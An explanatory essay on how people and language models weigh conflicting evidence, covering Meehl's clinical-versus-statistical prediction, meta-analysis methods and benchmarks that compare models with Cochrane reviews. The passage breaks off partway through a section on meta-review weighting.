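# Human judgement and machine synthesis in decisions with conflicting evidence

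## Conflicting evidence, decision support and the ways to divide a decision

Decision support systems give a person information or advice for a decision the person may still make. Examples include a hospital's risk calculator and a language model that reads trial reports for a doctor and recommends a drug. The work is harder when the evidence conflicts, meaning that parts of it support incompatible conclusions about the same question, because someone then has to judge which parts deserve more weight. Psychologists were comparing people with formulas at this kind of judgement in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers now also study machine synthesis, in which a machine combines several sources into one conclusion or recommendation. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, with some from courts and from systematic reviewing (the organised search for, and assessment of,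 all the studies on a question).

In a hypothetical case, a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a new stroke-prevention drug to a 74-year-old patient. Two large, well-run randomised trials have tested it. The drug reduced strokes by a quarter in one trial and made no difference in the other. In both trials, serious bleeding was more common among patients who took the drug.

The disagreement between the trials is a conflict between studies. Chance may explain it, or the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patient or used different doses. Reviewers call differences between study results "heterogeneity" when they exceed what chance would produce, and the sensible response is to look for the cause.

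The doctor then finds a hospital registry in which patients on the drug did far better than patients without it. Nobody assigned the drug at random, and doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. This is a conflict between sources of unequal reliability, so giving the registry the same weight as the earlier sources would be a mistake. The doctor has to judge the certainty of each source, meaning how confident a careful reader should be that its estimate is close to the true effect.

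Now suppose the hospital's program recommends the drug, but the patient has just told the doctor about two falls over the winter, and the doctor thinks the risk of bleeding is too high. This conflict is between person and machine, and a further trial might not settle it, because the question is which is more likely to be right about this patient.

Finally, a doctor and a program might agree on every number and still leave the choice open. Suppose that among 100 such patients the drug prevents two strokes over five years and causes three serious bleeds. A patient who dreads disability from a stroke may want it, and another with the same risks may refuse it. This conflict between values is easy to mistake for a dispute about accuracy, as research on diagnosis illustrates. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared statistical rules for diagnosis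 with doctors' own judgement and attributed the differences largely to the threshold each used for calling a patient ill. A low threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so the better method for a given condition depends on how much good a correct diagnosis does and how much harm a false one does.

### The tasks in a decision and four ways to share them

Someone has to find the evidence and appraise it, judging how far to believe each source. Someone has to weigh the sources against each other and produce an estimate, such as the two strokes and three bleeds above. Deciding is a separate task, which applies the patient's values and the hospital's resources to that estimate. Someone also has to answer for the decision by explaining it to the patient and bearing the consequences if it proves wrong.

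A person and a machine can share these tasks in many ways. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from systems that decide autonomously to systems that only assist a human decision-maker. Four arrangements cover most of that range.

| Arrangement | In the doctor's case | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The program recommends, and the doctor prescribes or declines | The doctor |
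| The machine decides, subject to veto | The program's prescription goes ahead unless the doctor stops it | The doctor, if the doctor steps in |
| Person and machine split the cases | The program handles some patients and passes the rest to the doctor | No disagreement arises, since only one of them judges each patient |
| The machine decides alone | The program prescribes | The machine |

Advice and veto both leave the final decision to the person, and rejecting the machine's recommendation is an override in either case. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A doctor who is too busy to review the machine's recommendation prescribes nothing under advice, but lets the recommendation take effect under a veto.

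A person and a program can also split the cases between them, which researchers call deferral when a rule sends some of the cases to the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats this as delegation, in which one party alone produces the judgement. When both parties judge the same case, a rule must combine their answers. A clinic that diagnoses a disease only when doctor and program both see it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more patients than a clinic that acts when either sees it, so choosing between these rules also means choosing which error to prefer. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring agreement may work better when the disease is rare, and accepting either signal may work better when it is common.

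The combined answer may differ from what either the person or the machine first proposed. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, distinguish selection, where the final answer is either the person's or the machine's, from exchange, where two price estimates may be averaged or two rival diagnoses may lead to a third. In the settings they discuss, the person remains accountable for the result. This fits a machine that advises, but it fits less well when the person had only a veto. When the machine decides alone, somebody who never saw the case has to be accountable for the decision.

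### From fixed formulas to systems that read

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of forecasting how people will behave or fare. In 1996 Grove and Meehl described the first as a formal method, such as an equation or an actuarial table, that arrives at a probability or an expected value. They described the second as an informal conclusion that a human judge reaches "in the head". In his book, Meehl concluded that the 20 or so existing comparisons strongly favoured the formal method.

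One of these early studies asked counsellors, all graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, to predict students' grades. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a reader's summary of the book, eleven counsellors were less accurate than a regression equation, and three were more accurate by margins that chance could explain. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation, though that result was borderline significant. The poor predictors among them improved a good deal when they saw the equation's prediction, and then did as well as the good ones.

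Many psychologists rejected the whole comparison. Gordon Allport, a leading theorist of personality, argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because his own circumstances might make it nearly certain or nearly impossible. The objection is sound as a point about causes but is little help to a parole board. A board that hears hundreds of cases and cannot tell in advance which delinquents are the exceptions will make fewer mistakes by relying on the group's reoffending rate than by guessing at exceptions.

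Sometimes, however, a person can tell that a machine's prediction is wrong. Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema one evening. The professor then breaks his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, and anyone sensible who heard the news would drop its prediction. A broken-leg case is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the machine's method leaves out. In the terms Campagner and colleagues use, the condition requires only that the person is sometimes right where the algorithm is wrong, both when it misses a disease and when it raises a false alarm. The condition leaves open how often this happens and whether people can tell a true broken leg from a hunch.

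Later counts of studies supported Meehl. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that by 1965 Meehl could find only one study in which clinical judgement had done better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg soon disputed that one. William Grove, David Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the studies the two were roughly equal in accuracy, which is a more modest result than the folklore around Meehl suggests, although a formula that only matches an expert is usually cheaper. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Grove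 judged that Meehl's early conclusion had held up well.

According to Dawes, a simple sum can do as well as an expert, or better, because people are good at choosing and coding the relevant cues but bad at combining them. His clearest evidence is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored particular features of each, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression model that used the doctors' own feature scores did predict survival, so the scores contained useful information that the doctors' overall ratings failed to capture.

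Dawes's other main example came from his own university, Oregon, where psychology teachers rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. He asked how well various methods would have predicted those ratings. The admissions committee's judgements correlated .19 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. A regression on test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38. When Dawes put the same three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the correlation was .48. Squaring the correlations shows that the methods accounted for about 4, 14 and 23 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so even the best left most of it unexplained. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the size of the gap between it and the other two is uncertain.

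Equal weights can beat weights fitted to the data because fitted weights are unstable when the sample is small. Dawes reckoned that a model may need 15 or 20 observations for every predictor before fitted weights outperform equal ones. Equal weights need no fitting, but each cue must have a known direction, so that a higher score on it predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Experts supply this knowledge. The arithmetic is most useful when the cues conflict, as when one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a strength on one measure should make up for a weakness on the other, but few know the spread of either well enough to say by how much.

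Inconsistency explains part of the experts' errors. Researchers built formulas that imitated individual judges, using weights inferred from each judge's past ratings, and the formulas usually predicted better than the judges. Goldberg found this for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the judge's general policy without the judge's inconsistency from case to case. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers judged whether firms were solvent or heading for bankruptcy. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and the formulas about 72 per cent. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, the formulas did better than the officers.

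In all this research, the person and the formula were given the same coded inputs and had to predict an outcome that someone could later measure. The doctor with two conflicting trials has a different problem. There is no file of past cases with known answers from which to learn how much weight to give one trial relative to the other, and much of the work is in reading the trials. The older formulas did not help with that work, because people chose the cues, read the biopsies and entered the numbers, and the formulas only weighed them.

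Language models changed this because they take in and produce ordinary text. The doctor can give one both trial reports, the registry study and the patient's notes, or ask it to search for the studies itself, and receive a written recommendation. The model appraises and weighs the evidence and, if asked, finds it too, without a person coding anything in between. The technology no longer imposes Dawes's division of labour, in which people pick out the cues and a formula adds them up, so an institution that wants this division has to arrange for it.

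The older findings also may not apply to language models. An equal-weights formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same numbers, and anyone can read its weights. A language model may answer differently when the wording of the question changes, and the reasons in its text are not a record of how it weighted the evidence. If consistency was a large part of the formulas' advantage over the human judges they were modelled on, researchers have to test whether language models share it rather than assume so from Meehl's results.

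Language models also change broken-leg cases. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the different errors of people and machines to unequal information and unequal capability. Information is unequal when, for example, a radiologist can talk to the patient but an image classifier has only the pixels. Unequal capability means that both have the same information but process it differently. A fixed formula with no field for falls would have ignored the patient's two falls even if a nurse had recorded them, whereas a language model can find them in the notes. That leaves the doctor to supply what nobody wrote down and to correct any errors they spot in the model's reading of the notes.

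### Synergy and augmentation

Whether a person and a machine do better together depends on what one compares them with. Suppose that, on 100 diagnostic cases with known answers, a doctor alone gets 80 right and a program alone gets 88. If the doctor gets 85 right with the program's help, the result is "augmentation", meaning that the combination is more accurate than the person alone. If the two together get 91 right, the result is "synergy", meaning that the combination is more accurate than either alone. If they get only 78 right, the program has made the doctor less accurate. Other writers call synergy "complementarity" or, like Hemmer and colleagues, "complementary team performance".

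Hemmer and colleagues observe that studies often make only the easier comparison, showing that people with machines outperform people alone but not whether they also outperform the machine. In the example, such a study would report a gain of five correct diagnoses, but a hospital that acted on it would make three more errors per hundred patients than the program alone. The poor predictors among Meehl's counsellors were in a similar position. If the person is more accurate than the machine, this problem doesn't arise, because any combination that beats the person also beats the machine. Whether the doctor and program together can reach 91 depends largely on whether they fail on different patients.

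Synergy is also a limited kind of success. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and that an overall gain can hide a group of patients for whom the combination does worse. Researchers can establish synergy only after they know the right answers, which doesn't help a doctor decide whom to believe about a current patient. Some decisions also have no single right answer. A later count of strokes and bleeds can show whether the doctor or the program estimated the risks better, but two patients who face identical risks and choose differently may both have chosen well.

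## How conflicting studies are combined, and how closely language models match expert reviewers

An estimate such as two strokes prevented and three bleeds caused usually comes from a systematic review. Reviewers set out their method before they start so that they cannot choose the studies or the analysis after seeing the results. Most of the seven steps behind the finished average involve judgement, although it looks like the product of a calculation.

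| Step | What reviewers do for the stroke drug | Judgement or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Specify the patients, the drug, the comparison and the outcomes | Judgement |
| Search | Look for every relevant study, including unpublished ones | Mostly mechanical, once reviewers have chosen databases and search terms |
| Selection | Keep the studies that fit the question | Judgement, against written criteria |
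| Risk-of-bias appraisal | Decide whether flaws in a study could have distorted its result | Judgement |
| Extraction | Copy out the numbers of patients, strokes and bleeds | Mostly transcription |
| Pooling | Combine the results into an average | Calculation, once reviewers have chosen a statistical model |
| Rating of certainty | Say how far to trust the average | Judgement |

The hospital registry from the doctor's case would lose most of its influence at the risk-of-bias step, because doctors chose who got the drug. For a randomised trial, reviewers ask whether anyone could have influenced who got the drug, whether the people recording strokes knew which patients had taken it, how many patients dropped out, and whether the published outcomes are the ones the researchers set out to measure. Trial reports often leave one of these points unclear, so careful reviewers may differ over how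 much benefit of the doubt to give.

### Two trials pooled in two ways

Suppose two trials of another drug give log odds ratios of −0.40 and +0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. The odds ratio is the odds of a stroke with the drug divided by the odds without it. Its logarithm is zero if the drug has no effect, negative if it helps and positive if it harms. The standard error measures how much each result could vary by chance. In the first trial, the drug cut the odds of a stroke by about a third, with a 95% interval of −0.60 to −0.20 on the log scale. In the second, the odds were about a tenth higher with the drug, but the interval of −0.10 to +0.30 includes zero.

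A fixed-effect average assumes that the drug has one true effect and that the trials' results differ only by chance. Each trial's weight is one divided by its squared standard error. Both weights here are 100, so the average is halfway between the two results, at −0.15. The standard error of the average is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of −0.29 to −0.01. The interval narrowly excludes zero, so the drug appears to reduce the odds of a stroke by about 14 per cent.

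Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the trials. To measure the gap, reviewers square each trial's distance from the average and multiply the result by the trial's weight. Both trials lie 0.25 from the average, so each contributes 6.25, and the total, known as Q, is 12.5. If the trials differed only by chance, Q would average about 1. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that expected value, (12.5 − 1) / 12.5, or 92 per cent. This means, roughly, that 92 per cent of the variation between the results reflects heterogeneity rather than chance.

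A random-effects average allows the drug's true effect to differ from one setting to another and estimates the middle of that range. The excess in Q implies a variance between trials of 0.115, which reviewers add to each trial's own variance of 0.01. The weights stay equal, so the average is still −0.15, but its standard error rises to 0.25 and the interval runs from −0.64 to +0.34. The drug might nearly halve the odds of a stroke or raise them by 40 per cent. Two reviewers could get the same average from the same data and still disagree about whether the drug works, only because they chose different models.

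With an I² of 92 per cent, the fixed-effect assumption is hard to defend. The random-effects result is also weak, because two trials are too few to estimate reliably how much effects vary. The Hartung-Knapp method, a standard correction for small numbers of trials, replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7 when there are only two. The interval then runs from −3.33 to +3.03, which is too wide to be useful. Averaging the trials may also be a mistake. If patients in the first trial took twice the dose, for example, reviewers would do better to report the two results separately.

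The last step is to rate how far a reader should trust the average. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, uses a system called GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence such as the registry usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness, meaning that the patients or outcomes differ from those in the question. They can also raise it, mainly when an observational study shows a very large effect. In the two-trial example, one panel might lower the rating one level for inconsistency and another for imprecision, which would make it low. A second panel might reason that the interval is wide only because the trials disagree,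 and so lower the rating just once, to moderate.

High heterogeneity does not always overturn a conclusion. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines pooled two trials of the vaccine Shanchol, which had cut cases over two years by 76 per cent in one trial and 45 per cent in the other. Heterogeneity was high, with an I² of 95 per cent, and the random-effects average was a 64 per cent reduction, with an interval from 19 to 84 per cent. The reviewers rated the certainty as moderate. Because both trials favoured the vaccine, they had little doubt that it worked, though they were unsure how well.

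### MedEvidence: the same studies, given to a model

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) reports that systematic reviews take 67 weeks on average, which explains much of the interest in using language models for the work. The paper's benchmark, MedEvidence, tests only the later steps of a review. A model receives the studies that a Cochrane review used, and the researchers check whether it reaches the review's conclusion.

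Three annotators turned findings from 100 reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The answer could also be "uncertain effect", if the reviewers had analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion, or "insufficient data", if the studies did not allow an analysis. The annotators kept a question only if the text available to the model included the necessary numbers from studies carrying at least 75 per cent of the weight in the review's own analysis. The model had the full article for 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstract for the rest.

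The answers to some of the questions depend on pooling trial results. One question was whether more patients survive when a bystander giving resuscitation presses on the chest continuously or pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials showed a significant difference by itself, but the pooled result showed 21 per cent better survival with continuous compressions (interval 1 to 46 per cent). One model correctly described survival as similar with both methods in each trial, but it did not combine the results and answered "no difference".

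The researchers tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, came first with 62.4 per cent of answers correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the order of the two means little. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4 per cent, which suggests that it was using the studies and not just recalling published reviews.

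Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), after which the gains shrank. Training a model to reason at length before answering had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, but a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's output beat the ordinary Llama.

Further training on medical text did not help in any comparison and usually lowered the score. Much of that loss seems to come from trouble handling long documents and giving answers in the required form. One medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, scored zero because it never produced a valid answer. Another, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, got 60 per cent right when it had only abstracts to read, the same as a general Llama model of its size. When all the sources were full articles, HuatuoGPT fell to 3 per cent and the Llama model to 38 per cent. These results are a good reason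 not to use those particular models, but weaker evidence that medical training harms judgement. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) compared Google's general model Gemma with its medically trained version, MedGemma, on conclusions from 81 published meta-analyses (reviews that pool the results of several studies). Given the abstracts of the original studies, MedGemma scored 2.72 out of 5 and Gemma 2.58, a difference within the margin of error. The best score for any model was 3.17.

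In MedEvidence, models were more accurate when the Cochrane reviewers had assigned higher certainty to the evidence and when a larger share of sources agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 answered 92 per cent of questions correctly when every source agreed and 41 per cent when none did. However, the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge whether each source agreed, and for a question with only one source, that is almost the same task as answering the question. Clinicians who repeated the judging matched the model's labels 74 per cent of the time. The gap between 92 and 41 is therefore probably too large, though accuracy generally rose with agreement across the models.

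Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance dropped by nearly 20 per cent. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) suggests one reason asking for grades may not work. It reports that researchers can recover the strength of evidence from a model's internal representations but not from its stated grades.

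For a human comparison, three clinicians with an average of four years' experience each answered 20 questions from the same texts, spending about ten minutes on each. They averaged 71.7 per cent, with individual scores from 65 to 75. Their nine-point lead over DeepSeek V3 is based on 60 answers, so it could be due to chance. For each question, at least one clinician answered correctly, but agreement among the three was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement).

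### Newer systems, from search to synthesis

A language model that has to find the studies itself may miss many of them before it starts weighing the evidence. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The subject is remote from medicine, but every article in the review had been classified by hand, so the researchers could count what the tools missed. The best of five tools found 42 articles, and all five together found 57. When the researchers gave two of the tools a university library login, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 to 82 articles and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most of what these two had missed lay behind paywalls or on sites that block automated access,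 a problem a hospital could fix without a better model.

Selection depends more on the model. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) compared four systems on 244 documents about AI and work, from research papers to news articles. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on whether to include a document in 82.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5 found 91.8 per cent of the relevant documents, more than any other system, but also let in more irrelevant ones. In the Spanish plume test, three tools had to identify which of 102 articles discussed the plume in substance. All three recognised the 18 that did, but they also included between 40 and 79 per cent of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. A review built on their choices would therefore greatly overstate how much research exists.

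The tools were better at extraction. Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code took from the articles when cataloguing them matched the original word for word. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that their system filled in tables of trial evidence with 91.7 per cent accuracy, which rose to 95.2 per cent after people reviewed 15.6 per cent of the cells. Extraction can still fail on simple fields. Shafqat and colleagues found that it was over 90 per cent reliable for titles and publishers, but that up to 40 per cent of attempts to extract authors and references were incomplete or failed.

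*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to MedEvidence for testing synthesis with current models. It also uses questions and answers from Cochrane reviews, but the models had to search the web for evidence and write a paragraph-long conclusion, while a filter hid the review from them. The researchers split each conclusion into single factual statements. They then calculated an F1 score, from 0 to 1, that combines how many of the model's statements the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions, and how many of the review's statements the model covered. The best of the first eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The review's own conclusion scored 0.95, so the scoring method does not explain the models' low scores.

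A true statement lowers the F1 score if the review doesn't support it, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that most of what the model wrote was false. Doctors labelled 54 of 129 sampled statements as supported by the review, 19 as contradicted and 56 as neither. Even so, between 45 and 84 per cent of the conclusions from the systems in the main test contained at least one statement that contradicted the review.

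Without the filter, o3-deep-research's score rose to 0.508. Letting the system use existing reviews is fair for everyday questions, since finding a good one is often the best thing a doctor could do. The lower score, with the filter on, is the relevant one for a doctor with two conflicting trials that nobody has yet reviewed. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522 with the reviews available to it, but about half its conclusions still contradicted the review at some point.

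Shafqat and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their comparison of four systems. They gave the systems about 4 out of 5 for summarising methods and key findings, but only 2.9 to 3.5 for future directions, and the systems were similarly weak on studies' limitations. No system was best at every task. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at screening but produced a more schematic synthesis than GPT-5 or NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering from uploaded documents. Because these were 2025 models and the syntheses were rated without scores, the ranking is less informative than the pattern across tasks.

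### Whether expert agreement is the right standard

All these tests treat an expert's answer as correct, which is safer for some steps than for others. The two experts in Shafqat and colleagues' study agreed on 92.2 per cent of decisions to include or exclude a document (kappa 0.80). The two doctors who checked statements for Jung and colleagues agreed on only 69 per cent of judgements about whether a Cochrane review supported or contradicted a statement (kappa 0.52). Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but experts seem to agree less when they must interpret a conclusion than when they sort documents.

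Reviewers may disagree more when they judge a whole synthesis. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools each write a synthesis of the 102 articles. Two of the co-authors then rated each synthesis from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and insight, without knowing which tool wrote it.

| Tool | Mean rating from the lead author of the original review | Mean rating from a storm expert who had not worked on it |
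|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.34 | 2.92 |

The first reviewer clearly preferred Claude Code. The second rated the tools similarly, with the first reviewer's last choice narrowly on top. Both rated accuracy above insight for every tool. The first reviewer's ratings alone would have suggested that Claude Code writes a good synthesis, and the second's that none of the tools does.

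The two-trial example shows how the same problem can affect an answer key. Reviewers who used a fixed-effect average would conclude that the drug lowers the odds of a stroke, so the key would read "lower". Reviewers who used random effects might write that there was "no significant difference", which MedEvidence's annotators recorded as "no difference", even though the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. More cautious reviewers would say the effect was uncertain. A model could give any of these answers for a good reason and still be marked wrong because the key contains a different one.

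Later evidence can overturn even a conclusion that experts share. One MedEvidence question concerned whether closing a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. The answer key recorded the conclusion of a 2015 review of three trials, which was "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", because in one trial closure had shown a benefit among patients who kept to the treatment plan, and the researchers marked it wrong. In 2017 two new trials and a longer follow-up of one of the original three all showed fewer strokes after closure. The model's cautious answer turned out to be closer to the truth, though this does not show that it had judged better than the reviewers, who rightly give priority to comparing patients as the trial assigned them. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in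 which most Cochrane conclusions remained stable over time.

Agreement with experts is the most practical standard for the steps that need judgement, but comparing a model with a single expert review is not enough. A better test would give the same studies to several independent teams and measure whether the model differs from them more than they differ from one another. Jung and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model they used as a scorer. It agreed with individual doctors about whether the reviews supported or contradicted particular statements 69.5 per cent of the time on average, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. A model that passed such a test could still make the same mistakes as the experts, and only further trials would reveal them. Extraction and pooling don't need a panel of experts, because anyone can check the numbers against the trial reports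 and redo the calculation.

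## Where machine synthesis fails when sources disagree

When a model's conclusion differs from a Cochrane review's, the score records an error but not its cause. Other researchers have tested for particular mistakes, such as counting one trial several times or leaving a disagreement out of a summary. Most of these tests use small samples or models from 2025 and earlier, so they are better evidence that these mistakes happen than of how often a doctor would encounter them today.

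### One trial counted as several

A large trial usually leads to a main report and later papers, which may cover side effects, particular groups of patients or longer follow-up. Suppose the favourable trial in the two-trial example, with its log odds ratio of −0.40, produced three papers that all give this result, and a program treats them as three trials. The fixed-effect average moves from −0.15 to −0.275, with an interval of −0.37 to −0.18. The drug now appears to cut the odds of a stroke by 24 per cent instead of 14, and the whole interval is well below zero, although the number of patients hasn't changed.

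A random-effects average gives less protection than one might expect against counting the three papers as separate trials. Its interval was −0.64 to +0.34 with the trials counted correctly, but it narrows to −0.52 to −0.03 with this error, because the papers' exact agreement makes the drug's effect look more consistent from trial to trial than it is. Even the very wide Hartung-Knapp interval shrinks to −0.67 to +0.12, which looks fairly encouraging, though it still includes zero.

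Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models make this mistake. In one case, the model started with the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine-prevention drug erenumab. In one task, the researchers showed it a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a different trial, ARISE, and asked which was independent of the first report. In a separate task, they added only one of these papers and asked the model to judge the evidence overall, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration. The right answer is yes for ARISE and no for the later analysis of STRIVE.

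OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts, and it did equally well with an asthma drug and a type of kidney drug. But when it had to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts, five for each treatment. It treated exact copies of a paper as duplicates. The error seems to occur when a second paper has its own title and reports something slightly different.

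The researchers ran the two tasks in separate conversations, so GPT-5.5 could not see its answer to one while doing the other. It could identify that two papers came from the same trial when asked directly, but it didn't use this information when answering other questions. A hospital could easily miss the problem, because the model would answer correctly if someone tested it by asking whether two papers came from the same trial.

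Four small models that anyone can download did no better. Qwen3-4B showed the same gap as GPT-5.5 for two of the three treatments, and Ministral-3-8B showed it for one. Gemma and Llama did not even reliably identify the shared trial.

Better instructions solved the problem for GPT-5.5. In two further cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. In both cases, its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave the independent trial credit. For the kidney drug, a general rule about papers from the same study was enough. Qwen and Gemma still made the error in every attempt, even with the labels.

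These results come from 14 clinical questions that the researchers selected, and only five isolate this mistake, so the results can't show how common it is in ordinary use. The test also records a yes-or-no label, not an estimate of the drug's effect. A model might mislabel a paper and still reach much the same conclusion about the drug.

Human reviewers can make the same mistake, especially when papers from one trial have different lead authors and omit the registration number. Krishna and colleagues note that Cochrane therefore tells reviewers, in its handbook, to link all the reports of a study. They also mention software that uses records from PubMed, an index of medical research, to find papers that probably describe the same trial. A hospital could do this matching before giving the model any papers, which seems safer than relying on the model to apply the rule.

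Matching papers to trials would not remove every effect of repetition. Krishna and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that tested repetition more directly. In one, paraphrases of the same information could influence models' answers more than separate documents that supported the same answer. In the other, repeating a claim from a source that models normally gave less weight could make them choose it over a claim from a better source.

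### Disagreement left out of the summary

A model might count each trial once and still write that "the drug reduces strokes" without telling the doctor that another trial showed no benefit. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this mistake. It cites earlier work in which a quarter of web searches on unambiguous questions returned contradictory sources, so models often have the opportunity to make it.

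A language model splits the summary into single factual claims, then labels each source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant for each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The main score is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the share of a claim's relevant sources that contradict it, averaged over all claims.

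In the doctor's case, "the drug reduces strokes" has one trial on each side, so the claim is in conflict and its ratio is 0.5. "The drug reduced strokes in one trial but not in another" scores zero, because Liu and colleagues count a source as supporting a claim even if it supports only part. In their worked example, four of the six claims were in conflict, giving a main score of 0.67. The same text would have received full marks on an older measure of factual accuracy, since every claim had at least one source behind it.

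The method depends on a language model applying the labels correctly, which the model mostly does. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict in 93 per cent of 2,293 examples. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the answer key.

They then gave three models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each of 100 topics. One prompt did not mention conflict, another briefly asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

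| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance made almost no difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's results slightly worse. The scores may exaggerate the problem because the method scores each sentence separately. A model that followed the attribution rules might write "Trial A showed fewer strokes. Trial B showed no difference." Most readers would call that balanced, but the method may count both sentences as one-sided. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the disappointing results.

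Showing a model the conflicts in its own answer worked better. The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract popular but false answers. Each model answered using search results, received a report of the conflicts in its answer, and then answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent when a prompt only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini gained only one point. Where the method had detected a conflict, Gemini's second attempt corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right answers wrong.

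In another example, the correction introduced an error. Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. The model's first answer was right, but its second was wrong because several official-looking sources listed chewing itself as an offence. ConflictScore gives all sources equal weight, so it can flag a disagreement but doesn't help determine which side is right.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies that decision using peer reviews of scientific papers. At many conferences, a senior academic reads several reviews of a paper and writes a "meta-review" that weighs them. The reviews often conflict. In the study's data, 65 per cent of papers received both praise and criticism for how far they advanced the field, and 42 per cent for the soundness of their methods.

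One system for writing meta-reviews sorts the reviewers' opinions by topic. If a topic has both praise and criticism, a language model rates each opinion from 1 to 5 on how specific, reasonable, well justified and academically plausible it is. Opinions with an average rating below the midpoint lose some of their weight, but never more than half. The system multiplies each weight by a score for the quality of the whole review, then gives the opinions and weights to the model that writes the meta-review.

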